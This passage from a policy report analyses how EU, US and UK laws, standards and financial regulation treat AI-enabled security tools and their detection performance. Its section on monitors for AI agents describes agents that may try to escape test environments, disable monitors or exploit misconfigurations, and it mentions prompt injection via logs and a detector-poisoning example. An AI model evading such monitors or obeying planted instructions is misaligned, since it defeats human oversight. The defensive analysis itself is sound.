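Whether the Cyber Resilience Act protects detection depends largely on whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The Cylance bypass of 2019 fits this definition well. On that reading, the maker would have to fix the bypass without delay and report it if criminals used it.

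But if every missed attack counted as a vulnerability, nobody could legally sell a detector, because the Act prohibits selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and makers know that all detectors miss some malware. One workable approach would be to count a reusable method for getting many different files past a scanner as a vulnerability, but not the scanner's failure to recognise a single new malware family. The Act does not make this distinction, so an assessor, a regulator or a court would have to decide where to draw the line.

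Even the broader reading would not require a particular detection rate. A vendor could fix each bypass researchers reported while its scanner slowly lost accuracy through drift.

### Where the two laws meet

Some products fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. An AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if the maker's declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection. This rule previously appeared only in the Cyber Resilience Act, but the omnibus added it to the AI Act.

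The shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness. Those requirements still apply, according to the AI Act text reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 77*. However, Article 15 of the Act treats evasion and poisoning as cybersecurity matters, and the requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act's annex mention neither. Under Recital 77, the maker of a high-risk product should consider both in its risk assessment, which partly closes this gap. How thoroughly the maker tests for them will depend on the assessor and the standards.

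A product covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure. DATUREX's *Recital 78* adds that following this procedure should not reduce the level of assurance for critical products. The Cyber Resilience Act also prevents makers of important products, such as intrusion detectors, from using an AI Act self-assessment to avoid the outside check on security.

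This arrangement does not cover the infusion pump, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. The pump's detector would have to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 directly.

### One intrusion detector, from classification to market

Suppose a company wants to launch an AI network intrusion detector in January 2028. The software learns an office's normal traffic, flags departures from it, and receives a retrained model every month.

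The company first checks the AI Act. The detector is an AI system, but it is not part of a lift, a medical device or any other product covered by the laws the Act lists. It will need an outside assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, but this does not make it high-risk, because that law is not on the list. If an electricity company buys the detector solely for cybersecurity, recital 55 keeps it out of the infrastructure category. Article 15 therefore does not apply.

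Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the detector is an important product in class II. The company assesses the detector's security risks and designs it to deal with them. The company might sign the monthly updates, restrict access to the training data and make sure a malformed packet cannot crash the software. It records all this in the technical documentation.

An outside assessor examines either the product's design and a sample, or the company's whole quality system for design, production and testing. The company could instead use a suitable European cybersecurity certificate at the "substantial" level or above, where one is available. If the assessment succeeds, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and starts selling the product.

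| Step | Does it test the detection rate? | Does it test behaviour under drift? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act classification | No | No |
| Security risk assessment | Only if the company treats missed attacks as a security risk of the product | Only if the company includes drift |
| Outside assessment | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Declaration and CE mark | No | No |
| Vulnerability handling after sale | No, though a reported bypass may need a fix | No |

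The detector could therefore reach the market legally without anyone measuring how many intrusions it catches. A conscientious assessor might ask for detection results, especially if the company advertises a figure, but the essential requirements set no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Monthly retraining may not meet this definition, even if the new model misses twice as many attacks.

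The company would have to prove more if a lift manufacturer built the detector into a lift and the detector's failure could endanger passengers. The lift manufacturer would have to declare the detector's accuracy, address robustness and monitor performance after sale. The AI Act also lets a provider include planned changes to a learning system in the first assessment, so those changes don't need a new one. An assessor could use this provision to examine how the company tests and approves each monthly model. But the Act does not specify how much accuracy the detector may lose before the provider must act.

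### When the rules apply

The omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules but did not amend the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act dates below come from the law as adopted.

| Date | What begins to apply | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act rules on assessment bodies | None |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting duties | None |
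| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses in Annex III | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining Cyber Resilience Act requirements | None |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for AI in regulated products | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year when the AI Act takes full effect.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply to them are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same product model. The omnibus leaves unclear whether retraining a detector counts as a significant design change. If it does, some vendors would have a reason to put off retraining. Otherwise, an old product could avoid Article 15 for years even if its vendor retrained the detector every month.

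### The standards behind the laws

Both laws state broad goals and leave much of the detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Makers may prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is usually easier.

The draft standard on AI cybersecurity is prEN 18282, published as *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible for it. The German catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. The draft may still change, and following it does not yet create a presumption of compliance.

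prEN 18282 covers only the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. It addresses poisoned data and models, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Its contents include adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, events that trigger new tests, and criteria for accepting the results. Drift has no heading of its own. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, deals with accuracy and robustness.

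The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which suits altered photographs better than malware. Its definition of model evasion is broader and has no such limit. Someone testing a malware scanner with only small changes could miss an attack like the Cylance bypass.

The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies them in its documentation. This is sensible because the known defences often reduce accuracy, but it leaves the assessor to judge whether the justification is adequate. Providers of AI that is not high-risk, such as vendors of ordinary security tools, may also use the standard voluntarily.

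Other AI Act standards are also unfinished. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 31 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for a standard on quality management. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that selected AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version.

The Commission has requested 41 standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act, including specific ones for antivirus software, SIEM systems and intrusion detectors. iTeh Standards' *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* lists some of this work, including basic questions such as what counts as a smart card. Delays matter most to makers of antivirus and SIEM products, who need an outside assessment unless they can use a suitable standard or certificate. Intrusion detectors need an outside assessment in any case.

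### Should standards bodies decide so much?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making under the AI Act. They objected that these bodies are private, have little experience of fundamental rights, and are hard for consumer groups to take part in effectively. Deciding how many attacks a detector in a medical device may miss also means deciding how much danger patients should face. Vendors have the staff to attend the meetings and a financial interest in the decision.

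Critics also complain about access to the standards. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft of prEN 18282. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and ordered the disclosure of several, mostly on toy safety. Skipping the final vote also makes it harder for critics to correct a standard before companies start relying on it, though CEN and CENELEC note that the enquiry is still open to all national members and stakeholders.

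Supporters of standards argue that companies need more concrete guidance than the word "appropriate". Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes standards as a way to turn legal requirements into processes that companies can follow. Without them, two assessors could interpret the same article differently. Standards bodies can also revise a test without Parliament amending the law, which is useful when attackers keep changing their methods.

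In the omnibus, the European Union gives late standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, by 16 months for Annex III uses and a year for regulated products. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards do not appear, but writing them also requires technical experts.

The case for leaving decisions to standards bodies is stronger for test methods than for the level of risk that the public must accept. Legislators could require every maker to report a detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, measured on attacks newer than the model, and let a standard specify the data and procedures. For most security tools, this requirement would have to be added to the Cyber Resilience Act. A standard for intrusion detectors could describe a good detection test today, but a product would not break the law just by failing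 it.

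## What do voluntary frameworks and technical standards ask for?

Under European product law, an AI intrusion detector can reach the market without anyone measuring how many intrusions it catches. Some voluntary guidance from governments and standards bodies asks organisations to measure detection, but none of the main texts sets a minimum detection rate.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile deals most directly with security tools. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing cyber risk. The framework lists 106 outcomes for an organisation to aim at, grouped under six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). One outcome is "Log records are generated and made available for continuous monitoring". A profile adapts the outcomes to a particular setting, and NIST has also written profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

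In the December 2025 draft, Megas and colleagues go through all 106 outcomes and suggest how AI affects each one in three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting the organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. A bank that uses AI to sort alerts would look under Secure for ways to protect the system's model and data, under Defend for how to use and check its results, and under Thwart for how to prepare staff for AI-written phishing emails.

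The Profile gives each outcome a high, moderate or foundational priority in each area. Megas and colleagues stress that foundational does not mean low, and that choosing priorities is subjective. They deliberately leave "AI" undefined and give anomaly detection and expert systems as examples, so the Profile covers an anomaly detector built ten years ago as well as a language-model agent.

### What the Defend column asks for

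| Function | High | Moderate | Foundational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Identify | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Protect | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Detect | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Respond | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Recover | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All outcomes | 28 | 43 | 35 |

Detect has the largest share of high-priority outcomes, 4 out of 11. But much of the advice under Detect is more about promoting AI than checking whether it works. Several entries state, without giving measurements, that AI spots unusual patterns faster than people and other automated tools. Speed is also little use if the tool reaches the wrong verdict, and the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested each missed at least 40% of attack alerts.

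Other entries are more demanding:

| Outcome | Priority under Defend | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Know which services it depends on (GV.OC-05) | Moderate | List the defences that rely on AI, and guard them against manipulation, drift and invented findings with human checks and confidence thresholds |
| Evaluate its risk management (GV.OV-03) | Moderate | Measure precision, recall (another name for the detection rate) and how often people override the tool |
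| Develop software securely (PR.PS-06) | Moderate | Run adversarial tests and block deployment if safety or quality drops |
| Stay resilient (PR.IR-03) | High | Harden models, combine several of them, and switch automatically to a trusted version during an adverse event |
| Confirm recovery (RC.RP-05) | Foundational | Check a restored model for remaining poisoned data, and confirm its accuracy and false alarm rate before declaring that operations are back to normal |

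The Profile goes further than the Cyber Resilience Act because these entries call for continued detection as well as secure software. But it sets no numerical targets, so an organisation whose detector caught 40% of attacks could follow GV.OV-03 by recording that figure every quarter.

No entry that calls for measuring precision, recall or false alarms has high priority under Defend. Learning from evaluations (ID.IM-01) is a moderate priority for securing AI systems in general, but only a foundational one for AI used in defence. These priorities seem reversed, because attackers keep changing their methods to get past security tools.

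The measurements also need interpretation. If analysts rarely override a tool, it may be accurate, or they may be accepting its verdicts without checking. A change can also improve quality in one respect and worsen it in another, as when a new malware model catches 92% of malware instead of 94% but halves the false alarms. Megas and colleagues note that the F1 score can hide this trade-off and recommend choosing metrics that fit the organisation's goals. This is sensible, but it makes results from different organisations hard to compare.

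The entry on supply chains (GV.SC-01) gives an example of poisoning. A network detector learns continuously from daily activity. An attacker finds out what triggers its alarm and repeats that activity without harming the network. The model gradually learns to treat the activity as a false alarm and stops reporting it, so the attacker can then use it in a real attack. Megas and colleagues advise organisations either to forbid such online learning or to validate the data. Forbidding it blocks this attack but leaves the detector more exposed to drift until it is next retrained.

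The Profile may still change considerably. NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and planned to publish the next draft by the end of the year. In mid-November, NIST's project page still listed the Profile's status as "Reviewing Comments".

### Control overlays

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) gives more specific instructions in a large catalogue of safeguards, or "controls". It covers both how strong a control is and how much confidence an organisation can have in it. NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a full set of controls with guidance for a particular use. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. A malware classifier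 would come under predictive AI, and a language-model analyst that chooses its own searches would come under agents.

The catalogue's control on malicious code, SI-3, shows what an overlay could add for a classifier. Organisations must run a scanner, keep it up to date and deal with false alarms that could make their systems unavailable. Under an optional addition, they also plant harmless test code and check that the scanner detects and reports it. NIST's standard baselines leave this test out, even for the most sensitive systems. An overlay could require the test and specify disguised samples, because a scanner that detects a well-known test file may miss an altered one.

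The catalogue's principle of least privilege limits users and programs to the access they need. An overlay could explain how to apply it to an agent. The catalogue already covers who may change a firewall, and an overlay could add who decides whether an agent may close alerts or write exclusions.

Progress has been slow. NIST hoped to issue the first draft overlay for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, a step before a public draft. By May, the publication list for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) still contained no overlay. Organisations will be free to choose which suggestions to adopt.

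### A common vocabulary for attacks

A vendor's statement that its product "resists adversarial attacks" means little unless buyers know which attacks the vendor tested. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft by Hamin, Apostol Vassilev and three others (2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A bank could use these categories to request a test of whether an attacker who can submit files and see the verdicts, but has no copy of the model, can evade the product after its release.

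The draft, published on 9 November 2026, follows the March 2025 edition in the same series. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. A new index of agent attacks lets other documents refer to individual attacks precisely. A buyer could use the index to request one test of whether prompt injection makes an agent wrongly close alerts and another of whether it makes the agent leak confidential logs.

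NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026. The taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary, but it does not require systems to withstand any particular attack.

### Monitors that watch AI agents

Companies that train or test AI agents also need detectors, because an agent may try to leave its test environment or do things its operator never asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments used for model tests.

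The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes the emphasis on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The practices are not aimed at companies that buy an ordinary malware classifier, but the guidance on monitors raises a problem that those companies also have with their classifiers.

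Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and practice 4 is to "Validate and Secure Monitors to Improve Operational Integrity". Securing a monitor makes it harder for an agent to switch it off or alter its records. Validating it means checking whether it works, for example by staging various forbidden actions and counting how many it reports. An agent with information about the monitor might still find a forbidden action that the testers had not tried.

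Other practices reduce the need for the monitor to catch everything. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting each agent's network access, using disposable infrastructure, and building ways to stop an agent quickly. They tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. They also recommend having people and AI systems attack the controls before organisations rely on them, but using AI for this only where an action outside its instructions could not harm critical systems. After an incident, they recommend verifying and strengthening containment before letting agents resume work.

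The agencies' definition of a "control incident" excludes one of the main risks for security agents, which is that an attacker gives them instructions. A control incident involves significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed the agent to take. If an alert-sorting agent closed an alert because an attacker had planted an instruction in a log, the agencies would treat that action as instructed, so the planted text would not be the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent disabled a firewall on its own initiative, that could be a control incident. A company with a security agent therefore needs response plans for both cases, although analysts may not know at first which case they face.

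### The UK code and the ETSI baseline

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal and divide responsibilities among developers, the organisations that operate the systems, and others. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Being a European Standard does not in itself make it a harmonised standard under EU law.

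Most of the code is about building and operating systems securely. Developers should protect training data, record where models came from, and test systems for security before release. Some provisions come closer to addressing continued detection. Operators should analyse logs to check that a model still produces the desired outputs and to notice drift or poisoning. Where appropriate, developers and operators should also monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security.

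A fall in accuracy nearly always affects security in a malware scanner but may not in a chatbot that drafts letters, so a security vendor has much more to do under the same provision. The code does not specify how large a change must be before anyone has to act, so a vendor could follow it just by observing that its scanner's detection rate fell by two percentage points a month for a year.

The code also asks developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Whether monthly retraining counts as "major" is open to interpretation. For tools built on another company's language model, a more useful provision asks developers to help operators prepare for model changes, for example by offering early access and fixed versions.

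### ISO/IEC standards

Several ISO/IEC standards cover parts of the problem. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, specifies methods for measuring how well a machine-learning classifier performs. A buyer and a vendor could use it to agree on how to define precision or recall, but they would still have to choose the test files, the decision threshold and what result is acceptable.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks using formal methods (mathematical proof). An assessor states a property, such as "no change of up to this size to these inputs will alter the verdict", and then tries to prove it. This produces a measurable result, but the assessor or the vendor chooses which changes the property covers. A proof that covers only tiny changes would not rule out another Cylance bypass. The standard also applies only to neural networks, while many malware classifiers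 use decision trees.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify compliance. The certificate shows that a vendor has a system for setting goals, assessing risks and correcting problems, but not that its scanner catches malware. ISO/IEC 27090 addresses security threats to AI systems more directly, but it contains guidance rather than requirements, so auditors cannot certify compliance with it.

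| Text | Does it ask for a measurement of detection? | Does it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Yes, including precision and recall | No, it recommends a process |
| NIST's control catalogue | Only through optional tests | No, the organisation fills in details such as how often to test |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | No | No, it defines terms |
| Key practices of October 2026 | They ask for validation of monitors that watch agents | No, they recommend a process |
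| UK code and ETSI baseline | They ask for monitoring of changes that affect security | No, they describe a process |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Yes, when someone applies it to a detector | No, it provides methods |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No, it concerns robustness | No, the user chooses the property to prove |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the organisation chooses detection as a goal | No, it requires a management process |

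No single threshold would suit every tool, but a standard could still require vendors of each type of tool to run the same test and publish the results. Buyers could then compare products and set their own limits.

### How voluntary texts come to bind

The law firm Crowell's client alert *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) predicts that the Profile could become a practical benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The Profile is still a draft, so the best evidence for this prediction comes from older texts.

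Government purchasing is the most direct way for voluntary standards to become mandatory. US federal agencies must use NIST's control catalogue for their own systems, and a 2017 executive order required them to use the Cybersecurity Framework. Defence contracts commonly require suppliers to follow SP 800-171, a NIST publication with 110 security requirements for protecting sensitive government information. NIST cannot impose that document on private companies, but a supplier that signs the contract must comply with it.

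In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported to the US Defense Department a score of 104 for its own compliance with SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. The following year, an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. According to the US Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the score for almost a year. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

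Making a voluntary publication binding works well for requirements that an inspector can check. SP 800-171 requires suppliers to protect their systems from malicious code, update that protection and run regular scans. An inspector can confirm that a scanner is installed and up to date. But suppliers do not have to show that it catches any particular share of malware, and making the publication binding does not add that requirement.

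The Pentagon may soon extend this approach to AI. Crowell reports that the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys, and Crowell expects it to consider the Profile. If it copies the Profile's wording, contractors might have to measure precision and recall without having to reach a particular level of either.

State laws can give voluntary frameworks and standards weight in court. Since 2018, an Ohio business whose security programme reasonably conforms to the Cybersecurity Framework, or to another recognised standard, has had a defence against some claims over data breaches. Under a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. The Texas law mainly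 concerns harmful uses of AI, not the quality of security tools.

Supervisors can have a similar influence without issuing a rule. In August 2025, US banking supervisors retired their own cybersecurity self-assessment tool and pointed banks towards the Cybersecurity Framework, among other resources. A bank can still choose another method, but it will find it easier to explain its choices to an examiner in terms the examiner already uses.

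British rules on connected devices are a close precedent for the AI code. In 2018 the UK government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for products such as smart cameras. ETSI turned it into a specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. In April 2024, UK law made parts of it compulsory. Makers may no longer use universal default passwords, and they must provide a way to report flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. These are among the easiest guidelines to check. If the AI code follows the same path, duties to report flaws and test major updates are more likely to become law than a duty to keep detecting attacks.

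A private contract can be stricter than any of these texts. Megas and colleagues suggest requiring vendors to disclose what their models and data cover and what support they provide during an incident. A bank could also require its vendor to report the scanner's detection rate every month, measured at a false alarm rate of 0.1% on malware that appeared after the model's release. If the detection rate stayed below 85% for two months, the bank could end the contract. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small clinic will usually have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

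## What do regulators require of the organisations that use these tools?

Regulators of banks, utilities and other critical services mostly leave the choice of security tool to the organisation and hold it responsible for the result, so their rules apply to AI-enabled tools without naming them. A bank, for example, must answer to its supervisor when an attack gets through, even if its vendor won't promise a detection rate. The rules also cover things that product law cannot easily reach, such as how the organisation sets up the tool and who responds to its alerts.

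### NIS2

NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water, transport, health and digital services. Each member state implements it through its own law. Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against cyber risk, and four of the measures it lists are directly relevant to security tools.

| Measure | What it means for a water company with an AI intrusion detector |
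|---|---|
| Incident handling | Someone must deal with the attacks that the detector reports |
| Business continuity | The company needs a way to keep supplying water if the detector fails or blocks a legitimate system |
| Supply-chain security | The company must consider the vendor's weaknesses, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them |
| Checking effectiveness | The company needs procedures for finding out whether its defences work |

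The fourth measure comes closest to a duty to keep catching attacks. A company that installed a detector and never tested it would struggle to show that it had complied. But the directive leaves the method open, so a company might test its staff with fake phishing emails and count unpatched servers without measuring what its detector misses.

The directive's recitals encourage organisations to adopt AI where it would improve their security, but the duties in Article 21 don't mention it.

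A more detailed regulation from 2024 applies to certain digital businesses, including cloud providers and companies that run security for others. They must automate their monitoring as far as feasible and minimise both false positives and false negatives. The regulation doesn't specify how to trade one against the other or what error rates are acceptable.

NIS2 also requires senior managers to approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. They can be held liable if their organisation breaks the rules. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

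After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident need not involve an attacker, as under the Cyber Resilience Act, so a water company would probably have to report a faulty detector update that disconnected its control room. It would also have to report a serious intrusion that the detector missed, but only after someone discovered it.

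### DORA

Banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2's duties on risk management and reporting. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, and as a regulation it binds firms directly.

Article 10 of DORA requires financial firms to have mechanisms that promptly detect unusual activity. They must set alert thresholds, devote enough resources to monitoring, and regularly test every detection mechanism. A bank must therefore test its detector, while the Cyber Resilience Act lets the manufacturer sell it without measuring how many attacks it catches. But DORA sets no minimum detection rate, so a bank could satisfy a lenient supervisor by testing the detector against a few well-known attacks.

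Firms must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select larger or more important firms for a red-team exercise on live systems, normally every three years. A vendor that retrains its model monthly would release about 12 versions between annual tests and 36 between red-team exercises. A bank using that model would need to run its own smaller tests in between, such as harmless simulated attacks.

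DORA's rules on suppliers could improve detection more than its rules on testing. A bank that buys a technology service stays fully responsible for meeting its own obligations. It must keep a register of its contracts and have an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. Contracts for those services must include precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets. The vendor must report developments that could materially affect its service, let the bank inspect and audit it, and take part in the bank's red-team exercises.

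A bank could use the performance targets to demand a detection rate at a stated false alarm rate. A vendor would probably prefer to promise 99.9% availability, which is easier to measure but doesn't measure missed attacks. A supervisor who wanted banks to focus on detection could ask to see which kind of target each contract contains.

The bank contracts with the vendor, so the bank may have little influence over the company that makes the underlying language model. European supervisors can directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. Most of them provide cloud, data and IT services, and none primarily makes security tools.

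Banks must report major incidents faster than NIS2 requires. Suppose a detector wrongly isolates a bank's payment servers at 09:00, and the bank classifies the outage as a major incident at 11:00. Its first notification is due by 15:00, four hours after the classification. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The final report must give the root cause, so supervisors could use these reports to learn how often failed detectors contribute to major incidents.

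Strelczuk argues in *From AI Regulation to Resilience Practice* that resilience teams can govern AI with the continuity controls they already trust. This works well for outages, since a bank that has rehearsed losing its scanner can use the same plan whether or not the scanner contains a neural network. It works less well for drift, because a detector that gradually misses more attacks causes no disruption to trigger a continuity plan.

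### The British sequence

British financial firms already have binding rules on operational resilience. Banks and insurers must identify their important business services, set a limit on how much disruption to each is tolerable, and stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. If a security tool could stop payments by isolating the wrong server, the bank must plan for that. Several documents in 2026 dealt with AI and cyber risk more directly, but none added a binding duty.

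The first was a joint statement on 15 May by the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. In the text on the FCA's website, the three authorities judge that the most advanced AI models can already do more in cyber operations than a skilled practitioner, and much faster. They advise firms to "consider adopting automated and AI-enabled defences" that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks. They add in a closing note that the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations.

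On 2 September the FCA published what firms had told it about using these models. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a blog on financial regulation, the firms found that models work best with specialist tools, validation, and limits on what the model may do, such as human approval for higher-risk actions and restricted access to sensitive systems. The FCA calls putting these in place "harness engineering". The law firm TLT reports that the Bank of England published a companion article the same day.

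On 19 November the FCA, the Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published a set of "effective practices" on AI. The PRA is the part of the Bank that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes the practices as non-binding and outside the regulators' formal expectations. The regulators encourage automatic patching where feasible. They also warn that advanced AI systems can give different results when they repeat the same assessment, so firms need to validate the output. They say human oversight should be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes".

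The regulators also want boards to seek assurance that controls are well designed and will work during an incident. For an AI detector, this means evidence that it catches attacks, which a certificate of secure development alone would not provide.

The same three authorities issued draft guidance on cyber resilience that day, with comments due by 26 February 2027. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, reports that the draft clarifies how existing rules apply to cybersecurity and adds no new ones. In practice, supervisors can still hold firms to such guidance through examinations.

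Regulators can also test firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) describes gaps in firms' defences found through CBEST, the British programme of red-team exercises for financial institutions. The Bank also plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 stress test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A stress test can show whether a bank would keep its services running if its detector failed, which matters more to customers than the detector's score.

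Outside finance, the main proposal is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it would extend existing rules for essential services to data centres and to larger companies that manage IT for others. A firm that runs AI-based threat monitoring for a hospital could then have its own security duties, instead of answering only to the hospital. The bill would also require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours.

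### New York and industrial control systems

New York's financial regulator has gone further than the British authorities in requiring particular tools. Its cybersecurity regulation requires larger firms to run endpoint detection and response, which looks for suspicious activity on individual computers, and a central system for logging and security alerts. A firm can use an alternative that is at least reasonably equivalent if its chief information security officer approves it in writing. An examiner can easily check whether a firm has these tools, but the regulation does not specify what share of attacks they must detect, so a firm could comply with a mediocre product.

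The same regulator published a letter on AI and cyber risk in October 2024. The letter describes how AI helps attackers and encourages firms to consider AI's benefits for defence, but it explains existing duties without adding new ones.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from several countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance is voluntary. It recommends keeping people responsible for safety decisions, testing AI before it affects live equipment, and having a safe fallback when it fails. The agencies are particularly wary of letting language models make safety decisions. A wrong verdict that might only disrupt someone's work on an office network could interrupt chemical treatment in a water plant.

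| Text | Binding? | Must the organisation test how well it detects attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, through national law | Yes | It must check whether its defences work, by a method it chooses |
| DORA | Yes | Yes, but with no minimum rate |
| UK operational resilience rules | Yes | Not specifically |
| UK statement of May 2026 and AI practices of November 2026 | No | No |
| New York's cybersecurity regulation | Yes | Not specifically |
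| New York's letter on AI | No | No |
| CISA and partners on industrial systems | No | No, though they recommend testing |

### How many financial firms use AI for security

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 37% of responding firms used AI for cybersecurity, making it the second most common use after internal efficiency (41%). Only 2% of all reported AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates the current generation of agents, so the shares for cybersecurity and fully autonomous decisions may well be higher now.

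Nearly half of the firms in that survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. The next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, the most important ones, as reported by Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. This figure covers AI of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many banks rely on the same detector, but it suggests that many firms are responsible for models they did not build and may be unable to inspect.

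Many attacks already involve suppliers. According to Investment Executive, more than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. The FCA has adopted new rules to speed up this reporting.

### What regulators have punished

The best-known penalties for weak cyber defences concern settings, staffing and slow responses. They do not turn on an AI tool's wrong verdict.

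In 2018 the FCA fined Tesco Bank £16.4 million over an attack in which criminals made thousands of fraudulent debit card transactions, many of them in Brazil. The bank's staff wrote a rule to block the transactions but entered the code for the euro instead of the code for Brazil, and took hours to notice that the rule wasn't working. The bank had plainly failed to check its fix, so the FCA did not need to decide how accurate the bank's fraud detection should have been in general.

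The British data protection regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million in October 2025 over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of 6.6 million people. Capita's security system raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. The company's target was to respond within one hour, but it took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer. Its security operations centre had too few staff.

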